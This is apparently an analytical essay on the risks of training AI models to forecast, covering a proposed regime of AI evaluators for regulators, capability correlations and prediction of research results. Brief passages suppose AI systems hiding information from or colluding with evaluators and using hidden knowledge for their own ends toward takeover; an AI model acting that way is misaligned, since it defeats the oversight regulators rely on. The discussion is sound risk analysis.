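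Accuracy may also have a ceiling. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will never meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance causes most of the remaining error. If they are right, AI will mainly make forecasts cheaper and quicker. That would limit both how many catastrophes forecasting could avert and how much advantage it could give an attacker.

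### Forecasts as a regulatory trigger

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives the most concrete proposal for using AI forecasts to improve safety. The economist Jason Abaluck would have regulators act when the forecast probability of a disaster gets too high. Many existing plans instead require a company to act once its model shows a dangerous ability, but that may be too late, and tests may miss the ability altogether.

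A government agency or outside body would run several forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specified disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if the company continued with its plans. Abaluck gives the example of a future GPT-7 that OpenAI releases before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The evaluator would estimate the probability that the model contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Development would pause if the estimated probability crossed a threshold, and could resume once the estimated probability of disaster after resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

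Companies might hide information from the evaluators, and AI systems might also hide information or collude with the evaluators. Abaluck suggests using evaluators of different origins, keeping their identities secret from the companies, and penalizing concealment, with penalties up to criminal liability. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action, and leaves lower thresholds to further analysis.

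Checking whether the evaluators are right would be hard. Suppose the threshold for stopping a release is 10%. If an evaluator gives a 12% chance of disaster from releasing a model, the regulator stops the release and nobody finds out whether disaster would have followed. If the evaluator gives 8% for another model and it is released without disaster, the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0064. The record would contain only forecasts too low to trigger a pause, so it couldn't show whether the alarms were false.

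Even forecasts whose outcomes become known would reveal little about an evaluator's accuracy, because disasters are rare. If the true risk of disaster were 1% per release, the chance of 20 safe releases in a row would be about 82%. At 5%, it would still be about 36%. A long run of safe releases is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluator's estimate of 1% was right.

Abaluck would therefore test the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as model release dates, scores on biology tests, success at persuading people to buy a product, and how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. For the last, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small neural network run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. These tests are reasonable, but they cover several of the capabilities that make forecasting dual-use.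 An evaluator that could predict from a laboratory's notes which plans would produce a leap in ability could also give excellent advice on which plans to pursue. The isolated computers and sealed explanations are therefore essential to the safety case as well as to protecting trade secrets.

In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI, and he wanted their forecasts to supplement the evaluators' until the models caught up. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably caught up on ForecastBench. That strengthens his case somewhat, though ForecastBench doesn't test forecasts of unprecedented disasters from confidential documents. He also concedes that his evaluators would show that some action was needed but not which action would work, since that is a causal question.

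His proposal, like the argument from mistakes, is an argument for accurate forecasts. It supports training models to forecast only to the extent that the training makes them more accurate than a general model with good tools can be.

### Which harms people name

Lee and colleagues give the fullest list of harms of any paper on training models to forecast. An AI forecast of a recession could frighten investors and help cause one. Attackers could plant misleading articles for a forecasting system to find, or distort prediction markets that developers use as training data. Developers could deliberately bias a model. Users could trust bad forecasts too much. A model trained on past data could underestimate the prospects of poor regions and discourage the investment that would have improved them.

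Supporters of AI forecasting have discussed three other harms online: faster AI development, repressive governments that control their people more effectively, and companies that can predict their customers better than the customers can predict themselves.

| Harm | Who names it | Effect of more accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users trust bad forecasts | Lee and colleagues | Fewer bad forecasts, but probably more trust in each |
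| Biased forecasts hurt disadvantaged groups | Lee and colleagues | Probably less harm |
| Somebody deceives or corrupts the forecaster | Lee and colleagues; Abaluck | More to gain from an attack, as more people rely on forecasts |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Lee and colleagues | More harm, if people act on forecasts more readily |
| An AI uses its knowledge for its own ends or misleads people | Finnveden; Abaluck | More harm |
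| Faster development of dangerous AI | Supporters online; the Forethought note, through fine-tuning | More harm |
| Repressive governments | Supporters online | More harm |
| Exploitative companies | Supporters online | More harm |

The last column is an inference from how each harm works, not a finding of the works in the table. Those works are one position paper, a few essays and proposals, and some online debate, so the table covers a small literature and is not a survey. The danger that recurs most clearly is that a person or an AI system will make the forecasts misleading. Faster AI development also recurs, in different forms. None of the works treats help with choosing weapons experiments as a harm of forecasting, although the argument about experiments applies to it directly. How often people mention a harm is therefore a poor guide to how serious it is.

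Lee and colleagues mostly describe harms from wrong forecasts, which training models to forecast better could reduce. The three harms that supporters name come from accurate forecasts and grow as training succeeds. Someone who reads only Lee and colleagues' list could easily conclude that the main risk of AI forecasting is inaccuracy.

Finnveden adds a risk that neither list contains. He imagines an AI trained to predict share prices that develops powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, while its developer sees only the predicted prices. If an AI can use what it knows for its own goals, but people can't extract that knowledge, a takeover becomes more likely. Forecasting training rewards models for the final probability, not for a clear explanation, so it could widen the gap between what models know and what people can learn from them. He therefore recommends research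 on getting models to reveal what they know, alongside training them to forecast.

Supporters' replies to the three harms they name vary in strength. On faster AI development, they argue that the net effect would be bad only if AI companies got better at building AI but not at seeing its dangers, and the people who could restrain them didn't improve either. The net effect then depends on who uses the forecasts first. The bad outcome is plausible, because AI companies have the best models before anyone else and can profit quickly from forecasting which experiments will work.

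They accept that some damage from repressive governments is likely, but expect better decisions in democracies to outweigh it. That is a guess about the balance of many effects. To counter exploitative companies, they rely on regulation and on spreading the technology widely. Finnveden similarly wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get such tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. Wide access helps customers and voters defend themselves, but it also gives attackers the same tools.

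Some supporters also hope that developers could use the models' forecasts to decide whether further improvement would do more harm than good, and stop if it would. But there is no agreed way to determine afterward whether it did more harm than good, so nobody could train or score a model on that question. A company racing its competitors would also have little reason to stop.

AI forecasts are in one respect safer than the prediction markets they may replace. A public market on whether a politician will be assassinated would pay people who bet on the death, giving them a motive to cause it. Asking an AI the same question privately offers no such payout. But it also leaves no public trace, so someone planning the murder could ask how likely each method was to succeed without anyone else knowing.

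## Whether forecasting skill can be raised without raising general capability

Finnveden's advice to favour understanding over building assumes that a developer can improve a model's forecasting without improving everything else. Comparisons across many models show that the more capable ones usually forecast better. There is much less evidence on whether training a single model to forecast also raises its scores on unrelated tests, and most of that evidence concerns calibration.

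### Two meanings of "separate"

Newer language models tend to be larger and better trained, so most of their abilities rise together, whether or not training one ability would improve another. Similarly, schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores both rise with age, but this doesn't show that drilling a child in multiplication will improve her reading.

Suppose a model's forecasting score is F = G + S, where G is its general capability and S is skill specific to forecasting. Suppose also that G and S vary independently across models, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The correlation between forecasting and general capability is then

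3 / √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95.

Forecasting training can raise F by one point by adding one point to either S or G, but only a gain in G increases the model's general capability. The correlation of 0.95 is compatible with training that works in either way. A low correlation wouldn't be reassuring, because forecasting training could still work mainly by raising G.

### Forecasting accuracy across models

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasting accuracy with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models with higher ratings forecast better. Accuracy also rose with the amount of computing used to train a model (correlation 0.67).

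Later studies use broader measures of capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compared this index with accuracy on ForecastBench and on questions about simulated games of Freeciv. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test of forecasting in simulated worlds, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

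| Forecasting test | Measure of general capability | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Chatbot Arena rating | 17 | 0.68 |
| ForecastBench, 2026 | Epoch index | 23 | 0.68 |
| ForecastBench-Sim, yes-or-no questions | Epoch index | 30 | 0.48 |
| CivWorldBench | Artificial Analysis index | 11 | 0.76 |

These figures are imprecise. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.85. But they all suggest that forecasting skill is closely tied to general capability. Scores on ForecastBench-Sim even correlate slightly more with the Epoch index (0.48) than with accuracy on ForecastBench's own dataset questions (0.43). If forecasting were largely a distinct skill, two forecasting tests should correlate more with each other than either does with a general index.

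*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, turned this kind of comparison into a test for AI safety research. The researchers were concerned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They start with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They put the columns on a common scale, then find the weights that make the weighted sum of scores vary most across models. This sum, called the first principal component, captures much of the difference between models because most benchmark scores rise together, so it can serve as a capability score. The researchers then correlate a safety measure with that score. If the correlation is high, the measure will improve as models get more capable, even if nobody works on safety.

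For comparison, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The median correlation between a single benchmark and the Epoch index is 0.90, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Forecasting therefore looks less closely tied to general capability than a typical benchmark, but not unusually so. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the index is built from those same benchmarks, which inflates their correlations with it. Forecasting scores also depend partly on luck, which weakens their measured correlation with general capability. If only 70% of the variation in measured scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.81 would show up as 0.68.

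Correlations between tests also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. The pattern is harder to see among recent models. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, most of which differed only in the underlying model. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points per question, ahead of its successor GPT-5.2 with 8.6, but the margin of error on each score was about four points.

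Market questions can also hide the link between general capability and forecasting skill, because a weak model that copies the market price can score almost as well as a strong one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on market questions when they could see the price, and by 0.036 a year when they couldn't.

By the standard of *Safetywashing*, better forecasts are poor evidence of progress on safety, because most of the improvement is what one would expect from a more capable model. But Ren and colleagues' method tests whether capability explains a safety score. The danger here is that training a model to forecast also raises its general capability, and a correlation across existing models cannot measure that effect.

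### Where more capable models forecast worse

More capable models usually forecast better, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found an exception. It tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on series that grow at an accelerating rate and may then collapse, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. The more capable models did worse at forecasting these series far ahead.

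The models had to forecast a number, such as daily cases, by giving its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Their score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is equivalent to adding up the Brier scores for the question "will the number exceed x?" over every possible x.

This score can heavily penalize a forecast that does no worse than another on a yes-or-no question. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a day, and two models both give an 80% chance that it will be above 1,000 in three months. One puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 500,000. Cases then fall to 500. Both models get a Brier score of 0.64 on the yes-or-no question. But the penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first model's penalty is 450 and the second's is 49,950.

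In the Freeciv games, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 for percentile forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for those 210 turns ahead. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, it was +0.45. More capable models also scored better when Merrill and colleagues turned the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities, so the difference wasn't due to the question format.

They found the same reversal in other data:

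| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics: accelerating growth, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years ahead from December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
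| US measles cases 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The two simulations suggest that the reversal requires accelerating growth as well as a collapse. More capable models detect the acceleration and extrapolate it further, so their highest estimates are far too high when growth stops.

The measles result is the best real-world evidence because it covers 1,339 state-level seasons that the researchers didn't choose for their severity. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that the trend had broken, so those results show that the failure can happen but not how often it does. The influenza data showed no reversal.

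The researchers also usually gave the models numbers without labels. When they named the country and said the numbers were COVID-19 cases, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling models that the measles series described a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Someone using a model to forecast an epidemic would normally say so, which would probably make the problem smaller. But labels made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis 46 of the 48 times they were asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation, then gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

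Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Both greater size and post-training made the long-range errors worse. Post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the collapsing series for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one. Changing a model's weights can therefore harm one kind of forecasting while making the model more useful overall. But this training was for general assistance, so the experiment doesn't show what forecasting training would do.

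These results make it more plausible that some forecasting skill is separate from general capability. More capable models don't seem to be reliably better at knowing when to doubt a runaway trend. A developer might be able to teach this skill without making the model better at much else. Training on yes-or-no questions probably wouldn't teach it, because failing to doubt such a trend barely affects the Brier score on a single question.

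### The lead of specialised systems

Specialised forecasting systems are more accurate than general models used alone, which might suggest that developers can already improve forecasting without improving general capability. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

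*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, estimates that elaborate tools and prompts give a bot a lead of about nine months over a plain one. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with such tools and prompts beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The best general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the lead was equal to roughly 6 to 12 months of general improvement.

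The lead may have grown since. Astral Codex Ten reported that several people in the field thought the nine-month estimate, by then about nine months old, was too low. In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten. This is probably because most competitors now use leading models, so the ranking depends more on tools and prompts, as Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found after the autumn round.

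However, the nine-month estimate provides almost no evidence about forecasting training, because the bots in that comparison used the same model, GPT-5, as the plain bot they beat. Their advantage came from their tools and prompts. Comparing ForecastBench's two leaderboards doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the Baseline board bars both tools and fine-tuning, while the Tournament board allows both.

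Small models trained to forecast provide better evidence on this question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better) on Metaculus questions held back from its training. Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times its size, scored 0.211 with prompting alone. Mantic's trained 120B model similarly matched Gemini 3 Pro.

These models forecast better than their size would suggest, as we would expect if training mainly raised the forecasting-specific skill S. But a small gain in general capability from training could also contribute to this result, and only tests on other tasks can distinguish the two explanations.

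Some of the gain is available without training the model. Metaculus fitted a simple correction formula to its bots' past yes-or-no forecasts and improved their average Brier score by 0.016, about as much as Turtel and colleagues gained from reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed.

### Before and after forecasting training

Chandak and colleagues tested their 8B model on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, before and after training it to forecast. The benchmarks were SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The model answered without searching for information.

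Calibration improved on all three. The trained model was better at judging whether its answers were right, even on questions unrelated to the future. The researchers suggest using this to reduce false statements, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer whose stated probability is below 10%.

They also compared the model's accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training. Beyond forecasting, they claim an improvement in calibration but not in knowledge or reasoning. Small changes in accuracy would be hard to interpret anyway. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

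Better calibration on these benchmarks is a mostly welcome side effect. As with forecasts, calibration can improve without the model gaining new knowledge, but it can still help with harmful tasks. A model with well-calibrated confidence in each step of a plan can check the least certain steps first, whatever the plan is for.

The calibration gain may also come more from the reward, which scores the model's stated confidence, than from practice at predicting events. Mehul Damani and colleagues had already used the same kind of reward on short-answer questions in other fields. If training on such questions improved calibration as much, forecasting practice would contribute little to the gain.

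Other results from the same project suggest that much of what the model learned was narrow. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of the model on 20,000 questions of different kinds. Training on open-ended questions raised accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions improved those forecasts but hardly improved the score on open-ended questions.

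If forecasting training strongly improved general reasoning, gains on one kind of forecasting question should carry over to another. They barely did, which makes a large effect on other subjects, such as chemistry, less likely. However, the evidence comes from only one small model, and the two question formats also reward different habits, such as guessing a name when unsure.

The researchers also tested whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, a gambler can guarantee a profit by betting against both. One of their measures, the arbitrage score, shows how much a gambler could exploit such contradictions. The main text reports that training improved this score by 44%, but the detailed results show an average improvement of 15%.

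On the individual checks, contradictions involving two events both happening fell by 75%, but the trained model became 46% worse on the simplest check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A general improvement in probabilistic reasoning should have helped with both.

The effect of forecasting training probably depends on the starting model. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 gained about 25 percentage points in accuracy on open-ended forecasting questions, far more than the Qwen3 model in the earlier experiment. Unlike Llama, Qwen3 had already had reinforcement learning for reasoning, so Llama may have learned general habits that Qwen3 already had, such as working through a problem before answering. If so, forecasting training would raise general capability most in models with little reasoning training, and less in the leading models of 2026, which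 have had a great deal.

Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning carries a different risk, because the trained model may also learn skills that help well beyond forecasting. In a further experiment, Chandak and colleagues first trained Qwen3 on 10,000 examples of Grok-3-Mini's reasoning about forecasting questions, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, though its Brier score was slightly worse.

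### Dangerous abilities left untested

None of these tests measured a dangerous ability directly. GPQA-Diamond comes closest, because it includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, but ordinary science questions don't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Chandak and colleagues report no tests of:

- hazardous biological or chemical knowledge, or practical help with laboratory work
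- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- carrying out AI research or predicting which experiments will succeed
- persuading or manipulating people
- inferring private facts about individuals
- planning and carrying out long tasks with tools
- deceiving users, or refusing harmful requests.

Turtel and colleagues and Mantic judged their models by their forecasts, and those results don't fill the gap.

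A nearly unchanged average on general benchmarks wouldn't rule out a large change in one ability. If training raised a model's score by 20 points on one test out of 50 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. Refusals also need separate tests because fine-tuning might make a model more willing to answer harmful questions without teaching it anything new.

The small amount of training also limits what these results can show. The final run by Chandak and colleagues used about 1,000 H100 chip-hours, or roughly five days on a machine with eight of the chips. A company could train a much larger model for much longer and have it search for its own evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists fine-tuning a leading closed model as a question for future research, since this would require its owner's cooperation.

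Chandak and colleagues hope that larger-scale training will have broader effects. They argue that a strong forecaster must reason about uncertainty, seek information efficiently and update its beliefs well, and that training complete forecasting systems at scale may improve these abilities. If they are right, transfer has been weak so far partly because the training has been small and restricted.

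## Predicting research results: faster AI development and weapons research

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether their forecasting model became better at predicting the results of experiments. Other researchers have tested or trained models on experimental results in AI, biology, chemistry and physics. Their work gives some idea of how much prediction can speed up research, but it doesn't show whether training a model on questions about elections and share prices would make it better at predicting experimental results.

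### How prediction saves experiments

The laboratory in the earlier example had 10 good ideas among 100 and tested all 26 ideas on its model's shortlist. If it could run only ten experiments, it would find on average one good idea by choosing at random from the 100 and about three by choosing from the shortlist.

| Experiments the laboratory can afford | Good ideas found at random | Good ideas found with the model |
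|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

The advantage shrinks as testing gets cheaper, and a laboratory that can test every idea gains only speed. Because this model flags 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, it can raise the success rate at most fourfold, and it helps much less when good ideas are common. If half of all ideas worked, about five of ten ideas chosen at random would succeed, compared with about eight of ten chosen from the model's shortlist.

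Prediction can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but it doesn't speed up the rest of the work. If experiments take half of a project's time and the laboratory now needs only a third as many, the project still takes two thirds as long as before. Prediction also doesn't shorten the experiments that remain, such as large training runs or cell cultures.

### Training a model on past AI research

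The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took pairs of competing ideas from papers at leading AI conferences, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. A model received descriptions of both ideas, with the results removed, and predicted which one had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Each test pair contained at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. The system could also search for related papers, but only those published before that date.

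Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as GPT-4.1 had before fine-tuning, even with the same search tool. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after the same fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. If so, fine-tuning mostly taught GPT-4.1 to use knowledge it already had.

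The scoring rule complicates the comparison with the untrained model. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but if GPT-4.1 had contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, it would have been right on 69% of the rest. Some of the gain from training may come from greater consistency rather than better judgment about research.

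A model might also score well by using shortcuts, such as picking the newer idea, because papers usually report that their own new method wins. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same when the older idea had won. They also had a language model propose other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% where it favoured the loser. Superficial features may therefore have helped a little, but they can't explain most of the result.

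To compare the system with humans, the team recruited 25 natural-language processing researchers to judge 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human accuracy to 60%.

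Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but the system gave 29 correct answers, compared with 22 for the experts and 27 for the best of them. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%. Still, the experts scored near chance, so even a modest predictor could improve on the judgment that laboratories rely on now.

The test most like real laboratory work used 33 pairs from an earlier study, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. Researchers in that study had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The new ideas were unpublished, and an AI system had generated about half of them. The forecasting system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

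The gap between 77% and 63.6% accuracy matters a lot. Suppose a model that picks the good idea from a pair of one good and one bad 77% of the time also flags 77% of good ideas and 23% of bad ones. If the laboratory ran its ten experiments on flagged ideas, it would test 2.7 good ones on average, compared with 1.6 at 63.6% accuracy and one if it chose at random.

### Ideas unlike past ones

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with a far smaller model, fine-tuning the 8B version of Qwen3 on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards in natural-language processing. It scored 77.1% on their test, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. However, the test data came from the same years as the training data, so the model was not predicting later research. On Wen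 and colleagues' test pairs, the best version scored 67.5%.

The harder test used 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. Qwen3 scored 13% before training and between 41% and 49% afterwards, while GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues also counted contradictory answers as wrong, so a model could score below 25%. Training helped Qwen3 in unfamiliar fields, partly by making its answers more consistent, but most of its lead over GPT-5 disappeared.

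The model's explanations are a further reason for caution. The version that did best on both outside tests learned to write shorter and shorter justifications, and sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons at all until the researchers penalised short answers. A laboratory could still use such a model to rank ideas, but it would learn little about why they work and would have no warning when the patterns the model had learned no longer held in the field.

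### When predictions decide what to run

So far the clearest tests of acting on such predictions involve AI research agents, programs that propose, write and run machine-learning experiments by themselves. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 24 hours on one H200 chip for each of 20 tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model with no training in forecasting compared them in a knockout tournament and picked one to run.

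Using the predictor raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 equals the best published result. The agent reached the score that had previously taken 24 hours in about 15 hours. The advantage was not very consistent. On a randomly chosen task, a run with the predictor beat one without it about 59% of the time, and the confidence interval only just excluded 50%.

When the researchers ran all the candidates and always kept the best, the score was between 0.748 and 0.759. Even perfect choices would therefore not have helped a great deal, because they could not make up for ideas the agent failed to think of.

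Running a quick trial also worked better than predicting by reasoning alone. In tests on past pairs of programs, leading models that only reasoned picked the better program 65–67% of the time. An agent that could first run experiments for five minutes was right 79% of the time. Adding such trials to the full system raised its score to 0.729, although they used computing time and slowed the agent at first.

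*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger speed-up. The models picked the better of two machine-learning programs only 61.5% of the time, but an agent that predicted first and then ran the promising programs reached its results six times faster than agents that relied on running every program. An agent makes many such choices, so a small advantage in each can add up.

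Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied what makes these predictions accurate. Working mainly at Amazon, they collected 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models. The experiments had taken about 172,000 H100 hours. Claude Opus 5 then predicted how much each proposed change would help. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 when the prompt contained only a description of the system and the change. It rose to 0.77 when the prompt also included records of earlier experiments on the same system.

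Records from other systems also helped, but less. In a separate set of tests, they raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They didn't improve the choice of experiments for every system, and they can mislead. For example, a simple statistical predictor predicted that a variant of one training method would improve a model called Nanochat, because the method had usually improved other models. But Nanochat already used the method, and the variant made it worse.

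When an agent could choose 24 experiments over eight rounds, records from the same system increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and records from other systems by 11.6%. These gains are useful but far smaller than the threefold improvement in the laboratory example. Even without records, the model was already much better than chance at choosing experiments, so it had less room to improve.

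Access to the records mattered more than the choice of model. Of 13 language models tested on one system, the weakest with records (0.64) ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Asking Claude Opus 5 to reason for longer made little difference. The models received the records in their prompts, and their weights were unchanged.

In these studies, AI agents acted on the predictions, not human researchers, so the results don't show how far people would trust such predictions. Most of the experiments were also small. The language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had between 100 and 190 million weights, and nobody has published a comparable test on the largest training runs.

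### Biology, chemistry and physics

Outside AI and experiments on people, the record is weaker. A 2025 study by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that language models beat human experts at predicting neuroscience results. The models saw a published abstract and a copy with altered results, and had to identify the original. Wen and colleagues object that this task was too easy. Even a small fine-tuned model got more than 80% right. Models may identify the original partly by checking whether the text is consistent, which they can't do when predicting an experiment that hasn't been run.

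*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. Specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025, half of them in biology and the rest in chemistry and physics. Models read each experiment's set-up and predicted the result by choosing an option, explaining it in words or giving a number, which had to fall within an acceptable range. The 15 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human specialists scored about 20%. The models were not allowed to search the web because they might have found the papers.

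By this measure the better models did slightly better than specialists, but specialists were much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Both rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Specialists were right about 5% of the time on results they considered impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A specialist could therefore safely skip some experiments, but a laboratory relying on one of these models wouldn't know which to skip.

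Forecasting training might help with this weakness. The models would have to learn to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because only correcting their stated confidence would turn every rating into "about 20%". Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting training made a model's confidence more accurate on general science questions, and that improvement may include some of this ability. If the ability carried over to unpublished experiments, training could make a model much more useful to a laboratory without teaching it any new science. This is a guess, because Sehwag and colleagues tested only general-purpose models.

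### Whether forecasting would speed up dangerous AI

Prediction can already accelerate some AI research, but it is much less clear that training models to forecast would accelerate it further. The Foster, Zheng and Wang teams all got their results without training a model to predict. Wang's results suggest that an AI company would gain more from showing an ordinary model the company's past experiments than from switching to a better model. The leading companies have the largest collections of experiment records. Wang and colleagues warn that the method could accelerate the development of more capable AI, or concentrate its advantages in organisations with large archives.

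Wen and Mule and their colleagues found that training on research results can improve a model's predictions of such results, but they trained their models for that purpose. Ordinary forecasting training uses questions about politics, business and sport, and Chandak and colleagues found little transfer even between two formats of news question. Such training would probably improve a model's choice of AI experiments less than training on thousands of experiments would. A developer who wants the benefits of forecasting can limit the risk by leaving research results out of the training questions, but would then give up the automated scientists that Lee and colleagues hope for.

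Supporters who reply that better forecasts would also make developers more careful are assuming that developers would get better at predicting dangers as they got better at predicting experiments. The tests with records are a reason to doubt this. An AI company has thousands of records of changes that raised or lowered a benchmark score, but very few of models causing serious harm. If prediction depends on having similar past cases, the company will become good at predicting which changes make a model more capable well before it can predict which model will be dangerous.

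The reply works better for safety problems that researchers can measure often. Wen and colleagues' test pairs included methods for alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. A company could use the same kind of predictor to find the safeguard most likely to stop an attack, and its safety teams could avoid as many failed experiments as its other researchers. The overall effect depends on how the company uses the computing time it saves. Under competitive pressure, it would probably use most of that time to develop more capable models, since most experiments already serve that purpose.

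Foster and colleagues' agent reached the same score about 1.6 times as fast. If experiments took up half of an AI project's time and all of them sped up by that much, the whole project would go about 1.2 times as fast. That speedup would be valuable to a company and would leave less time to prepare, but it would not be explosive. Larger gains would need models that also come up with better ideas.

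### Biological and chemical weapons

A weapons programme that learns by trial and error would, in principle, need fewer trials if a model could predict the results. How much this helps depends on what is holding the programme back. Knowing which experiments should succeed is of little use to a programme that lacks people who can do the laboratory work.

A randomised trial gives some evidence on hands-on skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and had them work without human help on tasks representing skills that could be misused. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety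 filters.

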